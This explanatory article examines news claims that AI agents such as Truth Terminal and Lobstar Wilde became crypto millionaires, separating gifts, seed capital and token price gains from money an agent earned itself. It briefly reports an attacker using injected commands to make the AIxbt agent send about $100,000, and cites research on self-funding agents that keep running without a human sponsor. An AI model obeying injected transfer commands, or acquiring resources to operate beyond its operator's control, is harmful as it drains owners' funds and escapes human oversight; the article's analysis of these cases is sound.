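# Separating AI agency from human speculation in AI earnings stories

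## What AI earnings stories report and the terms needed to read them

An AI earnings story is a news report, company announcement or social media post that credits an AI system with a sum of money. The usual headline is that an AI has become a millionaire. The standard case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X (formerly Twitter), whose followers sent it cryptocurrency in October 2024. Its holdings included about 1.93 million units of a token called GOAT. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) dates the first million to October 20. GOAT reached $0.52 in its first climb, a price at which about 1.93 million units are worth just over $1 million.

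Other accounts of the same bot gave very different sums. The crypto news site Unchained counted roughly $1.4 million in GOAT and $8 million in other tokens. A viral post quoted by the Daily Dot described a crypto "worth $150 MILLION". That was the value of all GOAT tokens, nearly all of which other people held, but the Daily Dot's paraphrase gave it as the worth of the AI itself. The accounts also differ on what the bot did. CoinGape's *Truth Terminal Becomes First AI Crypto Millionaire As GOAT Crosses $400M* reports that the bot turned $50,000 into $1 million through "strategic" investments. But the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had given the bot the $50,000, and according to *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), an article from the blockchain analysis firm Arkham, X users had sent it the GOAT.

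The Truth Terminal case matters outside the crypto press mainly because researchers cite it as early evidence that a capable system can turn intelligence into money. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) start with dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that suggest a capacity to cause great harm. Safety researchers commonly count acquiring resources as one, since money buys computing power, services and human help. Marino and Juels argue that acquiring crypto is virtually the same as acquiring resources, because crypto is easy to exchange for goods. Their most prominent real-world example is Truth Terminal, which they say raised the value of its GOAT holdings to over $1 million by promoting the token.

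Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, put the case to a slightly different use. They describe a possible future system that pays for its own operation and keeps running after its maker has lost interest, and they name Truth Terminal as a partial form of it that already exists. An agent becomes self-funding, in their scheme, when

E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is the revenue it can expect over some period and C is what it costs to run over the same period: model calls, outside tools, hosting, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Qu and colleagues have paid digital work and trading in mind as the sources of R. If gifts go into R as well, the condition becomes very easy to meet. They mention one model with a running cost of about a dollar an hour. At that rate Andreessen's $50,000 would keep an agent going for more than five and a half years without it earning a cent.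 Qu and colleagues are open about how thin the evidence is. They concede that most existing systems of this type live off a single channel, usually the launch of a memecoin, and that there is little sign so far of agents supporting themselves over long periods.

So the million dollars can support the researchers' argument only if it came from the AI's own actions rather than from human speculation. Readers need some terms to check this.

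### Agents, wallets and tokens

An *agent* is a language model connected to tools so that it can act. A model is an agent when it writes a product listing, posts it on a marketplace and answers the buyer's messages, but not when it only answers questions in a chat window. The *operator* is the person or team that builds, funds and instructs the agent and can stop it. Truth Terminal's operator is Andy Ayrey, who, according to Lazar, filtered out racist posts and chose which messages the bot replied to.

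People use the word "agent" so loosely that it can be unclear what the agent includes. In Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, the interviewer asks Ayrey what the agent is in this case, and whether it is the model. For questions about money, the useful distinction is between software and people. The agent includes the model, its instructions and the code that links it to its tools, but not Ayrey, however closely he works with them.

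A *wallet* is an address that holds crypto assets on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. Anyone who knows the address can send assets to it. Once Truth Terminal had posted its address on X, strangers could fill the wallet without the bot doing anything more. The *private key* is the secret code that authorises spending from a wallet. If an operator keeps the key on a laptop and the agent can only ask for payments, the operator controls the money, whatever the wallet is called.

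Marino and Juels describe intermediate arrangements, such as custodial wallets, where the user leaves the private keys with a service, and wallets that need a human signature alongside the agent's. They also stress that the ledger shows addresses and amounts but no identities, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell an AI's transactions from a person's. For anyone checking an earnings story, the ledger is excellent evidence of how much arrived at an address and when. It is close to useless for establishing who can spend the money, so the reader depends on what the operator discloses.

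A *token* is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. A *memecoin* is a token that carries no claim on any income, so its price depends on attention and the hope of resale. GOAT is a memecoin on the Solana blockchain. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that an anonymous user created it on pump.fun, a site for launching memecoins, and that Truth Terminal endorsed it soon afterwards.

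*Market capitalisation* is the last traded price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. A billion tokens with a last sale at 50 cents each have a market capitalisation of $500 million, even if the last buyer spent only ten dollars. GOAT passed $500 million in little more than a week. A market capitalisation, such as the $150 million in the viral post, is a value for all the tokens together, not for any one holder's share. Lazar gives a peak price of $0.85 and a capitalisation of almost $900 million, which implies a supply of roughly a billion, so Truth Terminal's 1.93 million tokens were about a fifth of one percent of the total.

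Two more terms describe ways tokens or money reach a wallet without a sale. An *airdrop* is a batch of tokens sent to a wallet for free, often to win the owner's attention or endorsement. Arkham noted that memecoins other than GOAT were turning up at Truth Terminal's address, possibly for marketing. A *creator fee* is a share of each trade in a token, paid to a wallet chosen by whoever launched the token. With a 1% fee, $2 million of trading in a day brings that wallet $20,000, whether the price rises or falls.

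### Five kinds of inflow

Accounting rules already separate inflows that earnings stories add together. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets these rules for American companies and non-profits, distinguishes contributions from exchanges. Its *Accounting Standards Update 2010-07* (2010) defines a contribution as an unconditional, voluntary transfer from a giver who gets nothing in return (the transfer is "nonreciprocal") and is "acting other than as an owner". In an exchange, each side gives something to the other.

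The distinction between the two caused enough trouble in practice that FASB issued a clarification, which Journal of Accountancy covered in *FASB clarifies accounting for grants and contributions* (2018). KPMG's *FASB clarifies how not-for-profits and others account for grants and similar transactions* (2018) explains that the test is whether the provider of the resources receives "commensurate value" in return. The guidance mostly concerns charities but applies to any entity that gives or receives contributions.

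The clause about owners keeps money that a founder puts into a business from being confused with a gift to it or income from its customers. FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* lists investments by owners, revenues and gains as separate elements of a financial statement. With one addition for the crypto market, these distinctions give five kinds of inflow.

| Inflow | Who pays, and for what | Example | Nearest accounting category |
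|---|---|---|---|
| Seed capital | The operator or a backer, so that the agent has something to work with | A backer deposits $10,000 for an agent to trade | Investment by owners, or a client's deposit |
| Gifts | Donors, who get nothing of similar value back | A fan sends bitcoin to a chatbot | Contribution |
| Fees on other people's trades | Traders in a token, under rules fixed at its launch | A 1% creator fee | No clean match; closest to revenue |
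| Income from sales | Customers, for a product or service | A reader buys an e-book | Revenue from an exchange |
| Price gains on assets held | Nobody, until someone buys the asset | A token goes from 5 cents to 50 | Gain |

The accounting column is an analogy. An agent is not a legal person, so any actual accounts would be the operator's. Still, the analogy helps readers catch some common mistakes. In February 2026 the company DXRG announced that more than 1,500 traders had handed $6.1 million to AI agents to trade for them. That sum is seed capital, which measures how much money people were willing to risk on the agents. An agent that lost all of it would have received the same amount.

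A single holding can also contain two kinds of inflow. On October 15 Arkham valued the 1.93 million GOAT in Truth Terminal's wallet at about $635,000. At Lazar's price of $0.52, the same tokens were worth just over $1 million. The increase of about $370,000 required no further transfers to the bot, because it was a price gain on tokens the bot had been given. CoinGape's version, in which $50,000 of starting money grew through clever investment, describes both the gift and the price gain as trading profit.

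Airdrops are harder to classify. A person who sends free tokens to a popular bot may hope for a post that raises the price, and such a post could be worth much more than the tokens. If neither the bot nor its operator promised anything in return, the transfer is still a gift. If there was a deal, the tokens are payment for advertising and belong under sales. Both cases look the same on the ledger. Creator fees are also hard to classify, because the trader who pays the fee is buying a token from another trader and may not know or care who receives the fee.

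### Three tests for capital the AI acquired itself

Knowing where money came from does not establish whether the agent acquired it. The three working tests below, which were developed for this reference, address that question. They overlap with Qu and colleagues' definition, which requires an agent to be able to acquire, manage and spend resources without a fixed human sponsor, but neither the accounting standards nor the AI papers state them in this form.

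An inflow passes the choice test if it depended on the agent's choices. If the money would have come in even if the agent had posted something else, listed a different product or made the opposite trade, the agent did not bring it in. Persuasion can pass this test, because an agent that talks a stranger into a donation has affected where the money went, just as a human fundraiser does. Money that an agent receives because its operator gave a good interview does not pass.

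The control test is whether the agent, and not only its operator, could spend or transfer the money. The consultancy Henley & Partners wrote that Andreessen's bitcoin went "Not to a company. Not to a human. But to an AI." Qu and colleagues likewise describe Truth Terminal as a chatbot that manages a wallet. But Lazar, writing the same month as the events, says that people kept trying to trick the bot into sending them its funds with crafted messages, and calls this pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey. Ayrey planned to give the bot legal authority over the wallet, which shows that it did not have that authority at the time. Unless someone else later took control of the keys, Lazar's description is the better guide, because it explains how a payment would have left the wallet.

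AIxbt is another agent with crypto of its own. Marino and Juels report that an attacker used injected commands to make it send about $100,000 worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. This is decent evidence that the software could move money.

An inflow passes the recurrence test if it would happen again in a flat market where nobody cared that the recipient was an AI. A one-off gift to a famous bot probably fails, as does a price gain that every similar token had in the same week. A customer who needs a translation and pays the going rate for it will return next month if the translation was good.

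This last test, whether the money would come again, is the easiest to object to. It matters little to a person worried about what one particular agent might do with its money, because a dollar that somebody sent as a joke rents as much computing power as any other. For that worry, the control test is the one that matters. But the papers use the stories to support a broader claim about what agents in general will be able to do. Recurrence matters a great deal for that claim, because the first chatbot to ask the public for money had a novelty that the ten-thousandth will lack.

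An inflow can pass or fail the tests in nearly any combination. A donation in response to a funny post may pass on choice but fail on control because the operator holds the only key. Creator fees may pass on control because they go straight into a wallet whose key sits in the agent's own software, but fail on choice because a stranger launched the token and the agent never mentioned it. Qu and colleagues cite a developer, Benavides, whose agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Choice looks plausible because the posts were the agent's work. Recurrence does too, because the money came through the platform's ordinary payment scheme, though it depends on the platform continuing to allow so many posts from one source. Control is more doubtful, since platforms of this sort normally pay into an account in a person's name.

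## The paper value and the cash value of a token holding

A reader should check how much money an AI made before asking where it came from. When the money is in tokens, news stories usually give the paper value, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the last price. The cash value, which is the money a sale brings in, can be far lower. In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger tokens that news reports valued at between $250,000 and $450,000. The stranger sold them within about fifteen minutes for about $40,000.

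### What a pool pays for tokens

One small purchase can change a token's market capitalisation, so that figure is not money that anyone has. How much the holders could get by selling depends on who is ready to buy.

Holders of many memecoins can sell at any time to a liquidity pool, a reserve of the token and a second asset that anyone can trade against automatically. Pump.fun, the launch site where GOAT began, now moves its successful tokens to its own exchange, PumpSwap. According to The Block's *Pump.fun launches DEX called PumpSwap to instantly migrate graduated tokens*, PumpSwap uses a constant-product pool, in which the two reserves multiplied together must stay the same after every trade.

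Suppose the pool holds X tokens and Y dollars. (The second asset is often SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, counted here at its dollar value.) The quoted price of a token is Y/X. A seller puts in q tokens and takes out D dollars, and the rule requires that

(X + q)(Y − D) = XY

Dividing both sides by (X + q) gives the dollars left in the pool, XY/(X + q). The seller receives the rest:

D = Y − XY/(X + q) = Yq/(X + q)

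*Characterizing Path-Independent Fees* (2026) and *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* (2026) both derive this formula, which leaves out trading fees. Since q/(X + q) is always less than one, a sale always brings in less than Y, however many tokens the seller has.

If a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000, the price is $1. A holder with another 1,000 tokens has a paper value of $1,000, but selling them all to the pool brings in only $500 and lowers the price to 25 cents. Selling in ten small lots doesn't help unless somebody else buys in between, because the dollars left in the pool depend only on the total number of tokens sold.

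The formula can also be written without token counts. If V is the paper value of the holding, the seller receives the fraction Y/(Y + V) of that value. For example, a holding whose paper value equals the total dollars in the pool sells for half its paper value.

### How Lobstar Wilde gave its tokens away

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. He gave the agent an X account, access to trading protocols and a wallet with about $50,000 in SOL, which it was supposed to turn into $1 million. Strangers then launched a token called LOBSTAR without being asked, according to Pash's *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. They sent the agent 5% of the supply and named its wallet as the recipient of the creator fees. CryptoRank's *Solana AI agent ‘Lobstar’ gives away meme tokens after social media request* reports that the agent issued the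 token, but ForkLog, like Pash, says strangers did. In the previous section's terms, the SOL was seed capital and the LOBSTAR was a gift.

On February 22 an X user called "treasure David" told the agent, Lobstar Wilde, that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent often sent small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who begged from it, but this time it sent its entire holding, about 52.4 million tokens.

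Pash blames the transfer on a crash. An earlier session had failed because a tool's name exceeded a 200-character limit. The replacement session rebuilt the agent's habits from old messages but did not recover the fact that the wallet already held the strangers' gift. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, mistook its whole balance for the new purchase, and sent it all.

HodlFM reports a different theory from an X user called Branch, who thought the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misplaced the decimal point and sent a thousand times as many. That would have emptied the wallet only if the balance was a thousand times the intended gift, which would be quite a coincidence. Pash's account explains more simply why the agent sent everything.

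### The price behind each headline

Dividing each reported value by 52.4 million tokens gives the token price used. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $440,000 when its article appeared. *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*, from the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua, also distinguishes the value at the time of the transfer from the later value. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports a value of almost $550,000 after the price rose further. The peak and June values below are the same 52.4 million tokens multiplied by prices from CoinMarketCap's *Lobstar price*.

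| Value of the 52.4 million tokens | Price per token | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| About $250,000 | $0.0048 | Paper value at the transfer, February 22 |
| About $442,000 | $0.0084 | Paper value after the story spread, according to ITC.ua |
| Roughly $450,000 | $0.0086 | Pash's estimate of the loss |
| Almost $550,000 | $0.0105 | Paper value after the rebound, according to SolanaFloor |
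| About $804,000 | $0.0153 | Paper value at the token's peak, February 23 |
| About $17,000 | $0.0003 | Paper value in June 2026 |
| About $40,000 | $0.0008 on average | Cash the recipient received |

Sources disagree about the second row. HodlFM and SolanaFloor both say the tokens were worth about $441,000 when they were transferred. But Lobstar Wilde posted soon afterwards that the gift was worth "a quarter million dollars", which fits the lower figure.

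The size of the pool also supports the lower figure. CryptoRank reports that LOBSTAR had $300,000 in liquidity at the time of the sale and $455,000 later. In a constant-product pool, liquidity grows with the square root of the price if nobody adds or withdraws funds. A price rise from $0.0048 to about $0.011, the price the next day, would raise liquidity from $300,000 to about $454,000. A rise from $0.0084 to the same price would raise it to only about $343,000. This assumes that CryptoRank took its second reading when the price was near $0.011, but the match is close enough to make $250,000 the better estimate of the value at the time of the transfer.

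### From $250,000 on paper to $40,000

Published liquidity figures normally count both sides of the pool, and in a constant-product pool the two sides have equal value. Liquidity of $300,000 therefore means about $150,000 that a seller could take out. At $0.0048 a token, the other half was about 31.25 million LOBSTAR. For the agent's holding the formula gives

D = $150,000 × 52.4 / (31.25 + 52.4) ≈ $94,000

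That is a little over a third of the paper value. At the higher price of $0.0084, with the same $150,000 in the pool, the proceeds rise only to about $112,000, because the dollars in the pool are the main limit. Nearly a billion LOBSTAR tokens existed, so the market capitalisation at $0.0048 was about $4.8 million. If every holder had tried to sell to this pool, together they would have received less than $150,000.

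The formula predicts the price more accurately than the cash received. *The Homogenous Properties of Automated Market Makers* (2021) shows that selling f times as many tokens as the pool holds cuts the price by 1 − 1/(1 + f)². Here f is about 1.68, so the price should have fallen by 86%, taking the market capitalisation to about $670,000. HodlFM reported a fall to around $600,000. But the recipient got about $40,000, less than half of what the formula predicts. Fees are too small to explain the gap, since PumpSwap charged 0.25% per trade at launch, or roughly $235 on a sale of this size.

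The pool may have been smaller than $300,000 at that moment. DexPaprika's *Lobstar (Lobstar)* lists LOBSTAR pools on several exchanges, so the reported liquidity may have been a total across several pools that a hurried seller could not reach in one place. But for the whole holding to sell for only $40,000, the dollar side of the pool would have had to be only about $48,000. The sale would then have pushed the market capitalisation down to about $120,000, a fifth of the low that HodlFM reported, and set a lower price than any in CoinMarketCap's record of the token. Price trackers can miss a low that lasts a few minutes, so a smaller pool is still a possible explanation.

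The recipient may have sold only some of the tokens. SolanaFloor and ITC.ua say that he sold all of them, while Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story*, says only that he "supposedly" did. Selling about 11.4 million tokens into the larger pool would have brought in $40,000. But a sale that small would have left the market capitalisation near $2.6 million, far above the reported low.

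A third possibility is that other holders sold first. The transfer was public and the agent had posted about it, so anyone watching had some minutes to sell before the recipient finished selling. If their sales had already pushed the price down to about $0.0015, the same pool would have paid him $40,000 for all his tokens, and the market capitalisation would have ended near $400,000. This comes closest to the reported low, but no news report describes these sales, and the explanation remains a guess. The ledger records the order and size of every trade, so checking it could settle the question.

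The paper value at the transfer was about six times the cash received, and the later headline figure was eleven times the cash received. Sources have continued to use the headline figure. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, gives the holding as "worth $441,000". *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) repeats about $450,000 but attributes it to the operator's estimate. An insurance policy that paid out on paper value would have given Pash $450,000 for free tokens that the agent could probably have sold for no more than $94,000.

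The cash value of the agent's later balance is also unclear. Pash writes that the wallet went from $50,000 to over $300,000 in three days, even after the mistaken gift. SolanaFloor attributes the recovery to trading fees and renewed interest. CryptoRank, which puts the balance at $324,000, adds that people were sending the wallet donations and new memecoins. None of them says how much was in SOL, which the agent could have sold at close to the quoted price, and how much was in tokens with small liquidity pools.

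### A price that rose after a mistake

LOBSTAR's price recovered quickly. HodlFM reports a rise of about 190%, from $0.0038 to around $0.011. Godbole reports a rise of only 32% over 24 hours to almost the same price, which implies a starting price near $0.0083. Both can be right because the price had been swinging wildly, so a percentage gain in a memecoin means very little without its starting time. Measured from the low just after the sale, the price rose about eighteenfold.

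The token's price recovered within about an hour after the agent accidentally gave away 5% of the supply, which suggests that the price did not measure the agent's competence. Pash attributes the recovery to attention, saying that people mocked the agent and that the mockery led to trading, which paid fees into its wallet. SolanaFloor counted about $42 million of trading within 24 hours. Traders may have been partly pricing the agent's skill at holding an audience, since its cruel reply to the beggar was part of why the story spread. But an error drew the crowd, and by June CoinMarketCap showed the token about 98% below its peak, although the agent had not become 98% less capable in those four months.

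Memecoin prices can also rise without much real demand. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (2025) found at least one sign of suspicious activity in 82.6% of the high-performing memecoins it examined. Some of those signs are only unusual trading patterns or conditions that make manipulation easier, so the share with proven manipulation is lower. One common method is wash trading, in which a person trades with their own accounts to fake demand. *From Hype to Collapse* (2026) describes other methods used on Solana. In the most extreme, a token's creator freezes buyers' accounts, so they see a healthy price but cannot sell. None of the reports on LOBSTAR presents evidence of these practices. Still, the practices are a reason to distrust any memecoin's price as a measure of quality, even when the AI attached to it behaves well.

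### Doubts about whether the gift was real

Some people suspected that the episode was staged to promote the token. Godbole quotes an X user who traced the funds and reported that the recipient's wallet sold quickly and sent the proceeds to another wallet that already held $50,000. CryptoRank says the agent may have made the mistake on purpose, and that some suspect it was following a human script.

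There was certainly a motive to stage the failure, since the agent's wallet earned fees on every trade. It also looks odd for a person with $50,000 in crypto to beg for $320, though plenty of people on crypto X beg for fun. On the other hand, Pash published a detailed technical account of the failure, and HodlFM found no public confirmation of the staging claim. But Pash had the most to gain, and the ledger does not show who owns the recipient's wallet. An honest accident seems somewhat more likely, but there is little evidence either way.

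Staging the transfer would not change the valuation much, because the pool pays the same for a token whoever sells it. But while a real accident is good evidence that the software could move its own funds, which the control test checks, a transfer planned by a person shows little about what the agent could do alone.

### When paper value is nearly cash

People value shares and major currencies at the last price every day, usually without trouble. The pool formula shows why. In the table, the holding always has a paper value of $250,000, and only the dollars in the pool change.

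| Dollars in the pool | Sale brings in | Share of paper value |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $94,000 | 37.5% |
| $1 million | $200,000 | 80% |
| $10 million | $244,000 | 97.6% |
| $100 million | $249,000 | 99.8% |

Large exchanges mostly use order books, which are lists of offers to buy and sell at stated prices, so the exact formula does not apply there. The size of the holding relative to the available buyers still matters. The objection is correct for the $50,000 in SOL that Pash put into the wallet, because SOL trades in very large volumes and a sale that day would have fetched almost exactly the paper value.

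The objection gets weaker as the holding grows relative to its market. *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (2012), which is about ordinary financial markets, points out that a large buyer's own purchases push up the price at which accountants then value the whole position, and that selling pushes the price back down. The paper therefore proposes valuing a position at what it would bring in if sold. Its examples include positions of about 5% of a company's market capitalisation, the same share that Lobstar Wilde held of its token. This valuation advice applies directly to Lobstar Wilde's holding, although the worst danger the paper describes, bankruptcy for investors who have borrowed to buy, did not threaten an agent holding a gift.

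When an AI sells a token named after it, other holders may take the sale as a sign to get out, and buyers can disappear just as the AI is trying to sell. Market depth measured on a quiet day may therefore overstate how much the AI could raise.

### How to report a token holding

A report on an agent's tokens should start with the realised value, meaning how many tokens the agent has sold and for how much. If the agent has sold nothing, the report should give the realised value as zero. It should then give the sale value at current liquidity, which anyone can estimate from the price and the size of the liquidity pool. The paper value should come last, with the price and the date, because a memecoin's price can double between the event and the article.

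A report on the tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away should give the roughly $40,000 the recipient sold them for, the sale value of about $94,000 implied by the reported liquidity, and the paper value of about $250,000 at the February 22, 2026 price of $0.0048. It should also include the main assumption behind the $94,000 estimate, which is that all $300,000 of liquidity sat in one pool and nobody else sold first.

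## How gifts and endorsements filled Truth Terminal's wallet

Strangers gave Truth Terminal its first tokens in October 2024, and people kept giving until the bot's holdings had a paper value of tens of millions of dollars. Lobstar Wilde got its first LOBSTAR tokens the same way in February 2026.

### Andreessen's $50,000

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in Wellington, New Zealand, made Truth Terminal by giving Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, extra training on his own conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus model. Ayrey had also set two copies of Claude talking to each other endlessly in a project called the Infinite Backrooms. One of those conversations produced a mock religion based on Goatse, an obscene picture that pranksters have been tricking people into viewing since 1999. Truth Terminal picked up the religion and posted about it constantly. Its first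 post on X was on June 17, 2024, according to Walker's October 2025 BBC feature, *An AI became a crypto millionaire*.

Marc Andreessen was one of the account's first few dozen followers, according to the online magazine Pirate Wires. In July the bot posted that the two were discussing whether he would buy it. Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become* reports that Andreessen asked if a grant would do instead, and that the bot answered with a list: a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for more training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for Ayrey. The two items with prices total $30,000 to $45,000, so $50,000 was a reasonable amount for the whole list.

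Andreessen sent about 0.866 bitcoin. Ayrey told Walker that Andreessen had first checked with him privately that the bot was truly autonomous. Andreessen did not answer the BBC's questions, but on his podcast he called the money a grant with no strings attached.

The Argentine news site MDZ reports in *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* (2026) that the bot made up a bitcoin address when Andreessen asked where to send the money. Anything sent there would have been lost, but Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post in time. Walker and Ettinger do not mention the false address, though inventing a plausible string of characters is a familiar mistake for a language model. If the story is right, the bot needed human help to receive the donation it had won.

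### How a stranger launched GOAT and the bot endorsed it

That autumn the bot posted about a new species of goatse, "Goatseus Maximus", and promised to keep writing about it until it existed. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* calls the result an illustration of hyperstition, a fiction that comes true because people act on it. On October 10, 2024, an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to a new memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT. Another X user invited the bot to share a Solana address so people could send it the tokens. The bot posted one, and nearly two million GOAT arrived.

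Ayrey then had to decide whether the bot could promote the coin, because it cannot post without him. He told Walker that he asked the model several times whether it endorsed or condemned GOAT. Every answer was an endorsement, so he approved the post.

Asking repeatedly is a sensible precaution, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. But the only available count of how often Ayrey asked is "several", which makes it hard to judge how much the repetition proves. A model that endorsed the coin in only 80% of its answers would still endorse it five times in a row about a third of the time. There was little doubt about the answer anyway, because the model was steeped in Goatse jokes and the coin was named after one of its own posts.

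GOAT's price jumped when Truth Terminal posted about the coin, according to Ettinger. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* also partly credits the endorsements for GOAT's success. Neither source separates the effect of the endorsements from the effect of people who were already buying.

Andreessen denied any connection to GOAT, and Ayrey says that neither he nor the bot created it. Lazar accepts that an unknown person launched the coin, but notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he meant to do something similar. Ettinger quotes a conversation from the Infinite Backrooms in which Truth Terminal lists a "token launch to get $5MM" among its goals. The conversation was probably written in the summer, although Ettinger presents the token launch as a plan for after GOAT. It describes the grant as recent and gives the follower count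 as 8,500, when the account had more than 63,000 by mid-October. The person who launched GOAT may never have seen this conversation.

### $150 million, $300,000 and the first million

An X account called AISafetyMemes published the viral post with the $150 million figure on October 15. That figure was the token's market capitalisation, which implies a price of 15 cents. At that price, the bot's 1.93 million tokens were worth about $290,000. A sceptic on X who looked at the wallet the same day valued it at $300,000, close to that estimate. The figure in the viral post was therefore about five hundred times the value of what the bot held.

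At GOAT's first peak of 52 cents, the holding was worth $1,003,600. Passing a million dollars had a special appeal because Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had proposed a new version of the Turing test that an AI would pass by making that amount. Ettinger reports that some people thought Truth Terminal was about to pass.

The bot soon stopped being a millionaire. Lazar writes that the price plunged after someone noticed a spelling error in one of the bot's posts and wrongly concluded that a human was writing them. The price recovered within days, and at 70 cents on October 25, the bot's holding was worth $1.35 million.

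The gift was worth much less when people made it. CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price* records a low of $0.0000195 on the day of the launch. At that price, 1.93 million GOAT would have cost about $38. The tokens came in several transfers and most of the senders probably paid more, but anyone who bought in the first hours could have sent the bot tokens that cost very little and later became worth a fortune. Nearly all of the million dollars came from a price rise driven by later buyers, who sent the bot nothing.

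### Which peak is right, $50 million or $66 million?

GOAT kept rising and reached $1.36 on November 17, but even then the original 1.93 million tokens were worth only about $2.6 million. Walker puts the peak value of the bot's holdings in the tens of millions, so most of it came from other tokens.

Walker says in one passage that the wallet was worth about $50 million at its peak in 2025, and in another that the holdings peaked at more than $66 million in early 2025. The article converts the two figures to pounds at different rates, which suggests that they came from different sources. It gives $50 million as £37 million (74 pence to the dollar) and $66 million as £45 million (68 pence).

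A sale in January 2025 helps explain the higher figure. Vasileva reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that Ayrey sold 15 million units of the memecoin Fartcoin directly to a single buyer, to avoid crashing the market. The remaining holdings were worth $43 million on paper. At the reported price of $1.45 each, the tokens sold were worth almost $22 million, so the holdings just before the sale came to about $65 million.

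| Holding just before the sale | Paper value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fartcoin, about 20.1 million tokens | $29 million | 45% |
| BORI, a token someone had airdropped | $25 million | 39% |
| GOAT and hundreds of other tokens | $11 million | 16% |

The Fartcoin row relies on a correction to Vasileva's article, which lists the wallet's remaining holding as 5.1 billion tokens worth $7.41 million. At $1.45 each, $7.41 million is 5.1 million tokens. Adding the 15 million sold gives 20.1 million, close to the 20 million that CoinGape reported arriving in October. The table's $43 million is also assumed to include the Fartcoin that the wallet kept.

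$66 million is the better figure for the peak. The $50 million figure may date from after the sale, or it may leave out one of the wallets, since Ayrey was moving tokens to new addresses at the time. The article doesn't make clear which.

Both figures are paper values, and the $66 million is a weak one. More than a third of it was BORI, which Vasileva counts as 90,000 tokens worth over $25 million, or about $280 each. Vasileva warns that selling the donated tokens would essentially kill the projects behind them. The Fartcoin sale is the only part of the peak known to have raised a large sum. Vasileva does not give the price, but a buyer who takes 15 million tokens at once and promises to hold them usually expects a discount.

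The wallet's present value is unknown. CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?* reports that Ayrey later moved the holdings again, so the old addresses no longer show what the bot has. Delta's *Goatseus Maximus* gives a GOAT price of 1.38 cents on August 12, 2026, and CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* shows a market capitalisation of $14.1 million later that month, 99% below the peak. At that valuation, the gifted tokens that made the bot a millionaire are worth about $27,000. In January 2025, Vasileva estimated that the bot held around 0.5% of the GOAT supply, more than twice the original gift. If the bot still has all of those tokens, they are worth about $70,000.

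Even so, MDZ opened its 2026 article by saying that an AI had earned $66 million and could not spend a cent of it.

### What the givers wanted

Andreessen's gift of bitcoin is the simplest case. He knew what he was paying for, he received nothing he could sell, and the gift did not make bitcoin more valuable. He gave as a patron, perhaps partly because he liked the joke.

Ettinger writes that many GOAT holders also sent the bot tokens to show their appreciation after it posted about the coin. A stranger gift was a token called SCOOP. According to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*, fans searched the logs of the two Claude models and found a passage describing a memecoin of that name, with half the supply reserved for the speaker. Someone launched it and sent that half to Truth Terminal. The bot's SCOOP tokens were worth more than $7 million on paper one morning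 and $4.4 million soon afterwards. Because the bot held half the supply, selling all its tokens into a liquidity pool would have raised at most half their paper value.

The third motive was promotion. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard, because anyone who looked it up would see the name of every token in it. By late October 2024 it held more than 300 kinds of token, most with no real value, and by January more than 500. Pirate Wires says that scammers and fans made thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour and sent it some, hoping that the visibility would raise the price. Such gifts cost the giver very little. A promoter who owns a token's entire supply and gives away 2% of it comes out ahead on paper if the price then rises by slightly more than 2%.

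Fartcoin shows how much these gifts could gain in value. Truth Terminal came up with the idea and an unidentified person launched the coin, according to Fortune (2024). The 20 million tokens sent to the bot were 2% of the supply and worth $40,000 on arrival. When they reached $25 million, CoinGape reported that the bot had turned an "initial $40k investment" into that sum. The bot had invested nothing, and more than 99% of the $25 million came from the rise in the tokens' price.

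Gifts sent as thanks are hard to tell apart from gifts sent as promotion. Ettinger describes the GOAT gifts as thanks for the endorsement, while Ayrey told Walker that people give memecoins to public figures in the hope of getting an endorsement, and that this happened with GOAT. Both accounts can be true, even of the same sender, since a GOAT holder who thanked the bot in public was also advertising GOAT. Comparing the times of the transfers and the bot's posts would at least show which gifts came before the posts.

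### Memecoin gifts to people

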